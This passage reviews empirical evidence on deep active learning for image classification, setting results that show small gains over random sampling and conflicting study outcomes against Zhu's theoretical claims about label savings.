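Researchers have mostly tested active learning with neural networks on ordinary classification, where the gains over labelling examples at random are small. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) used three image datasets and a standard network, ResNet18. Each learner received 500 labels per round, up to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 depending on the dataset. The researchers repeated every experiment 20 times and scored each method by its test accuracy averaged over all rounds.

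Active learning alone raised this score by 1 to 4% compared with random sampling. Other ways of coping with few labels raised it far more, by up to 60% when combined with random sampling. Some of these methods alter the labelled images to create more examples, and others first train the network on other images or on unlabelled ones. They also often need less computation, because active learning retrains the network after every round, up to 60 times in these experiments.

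Some active learning strategies still beat random sampling by a statistically significant margin when Werner and colleagues added them to the best combination of the other methods. These were mainly strategies that select images for which the network's predictions are uncertain. Choosing a varied set of images did not consistently help. None of the strategies in the study computes a version space, so the study provides little evidence about CAL itself.

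A one-point gain in accuracy can correspond to a much larger percentage saving in labels. If a network's error falls in proportion to 1/√m after m random labels, then lowering it from 10% to 9% takes 23% more labels. A strategy that achieved the same improvement by asking better questions, without the extra labels, would use nearly a fifth fewer labels than random sampling needs to reach 9%.

These results can be reconciled with Zhu's theorem for NeuralCAL++, which he presents as an explanation of why deep active learning works so well in practice. The label savings he proves become large only at high accuracy. For NeuralCAL with β = 1 and an error 10 percentage points above the best possible, the saving is at most a factor of about 3, before constants and with the most favourable θ. His algorithms also choose the network's size to match the target and consider every surviving network, whereas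 the strategies in the experiments rely on the confidence of a single network. The experiments do undermine the claim that practice already shows exponential savings, and I would give them more weight than the theorem in predicting what a designer will gain today.

Studies of active learning also reach conflicting results, several of which Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) list in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. In one earlier study, random sampling beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments. When another group repeated a large comparison, more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random sampling. Three surveys all found that asking about uncertain examples works best, but each recommended a different way of measuring uncertainty.

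Gonsior and colleagues suspect that much of the conflict comes from choices that experimenters rarely examine, such as the number of labels per round or the initial examples. They ran 4.6 million combinations of such choices, with 92 datasets and 28 strategies, and found that even how a given strategy is implemented has a surprising influence on the result. A designer with a new robot cannot settle these choices by trying them all, because each trial needs its own labels.
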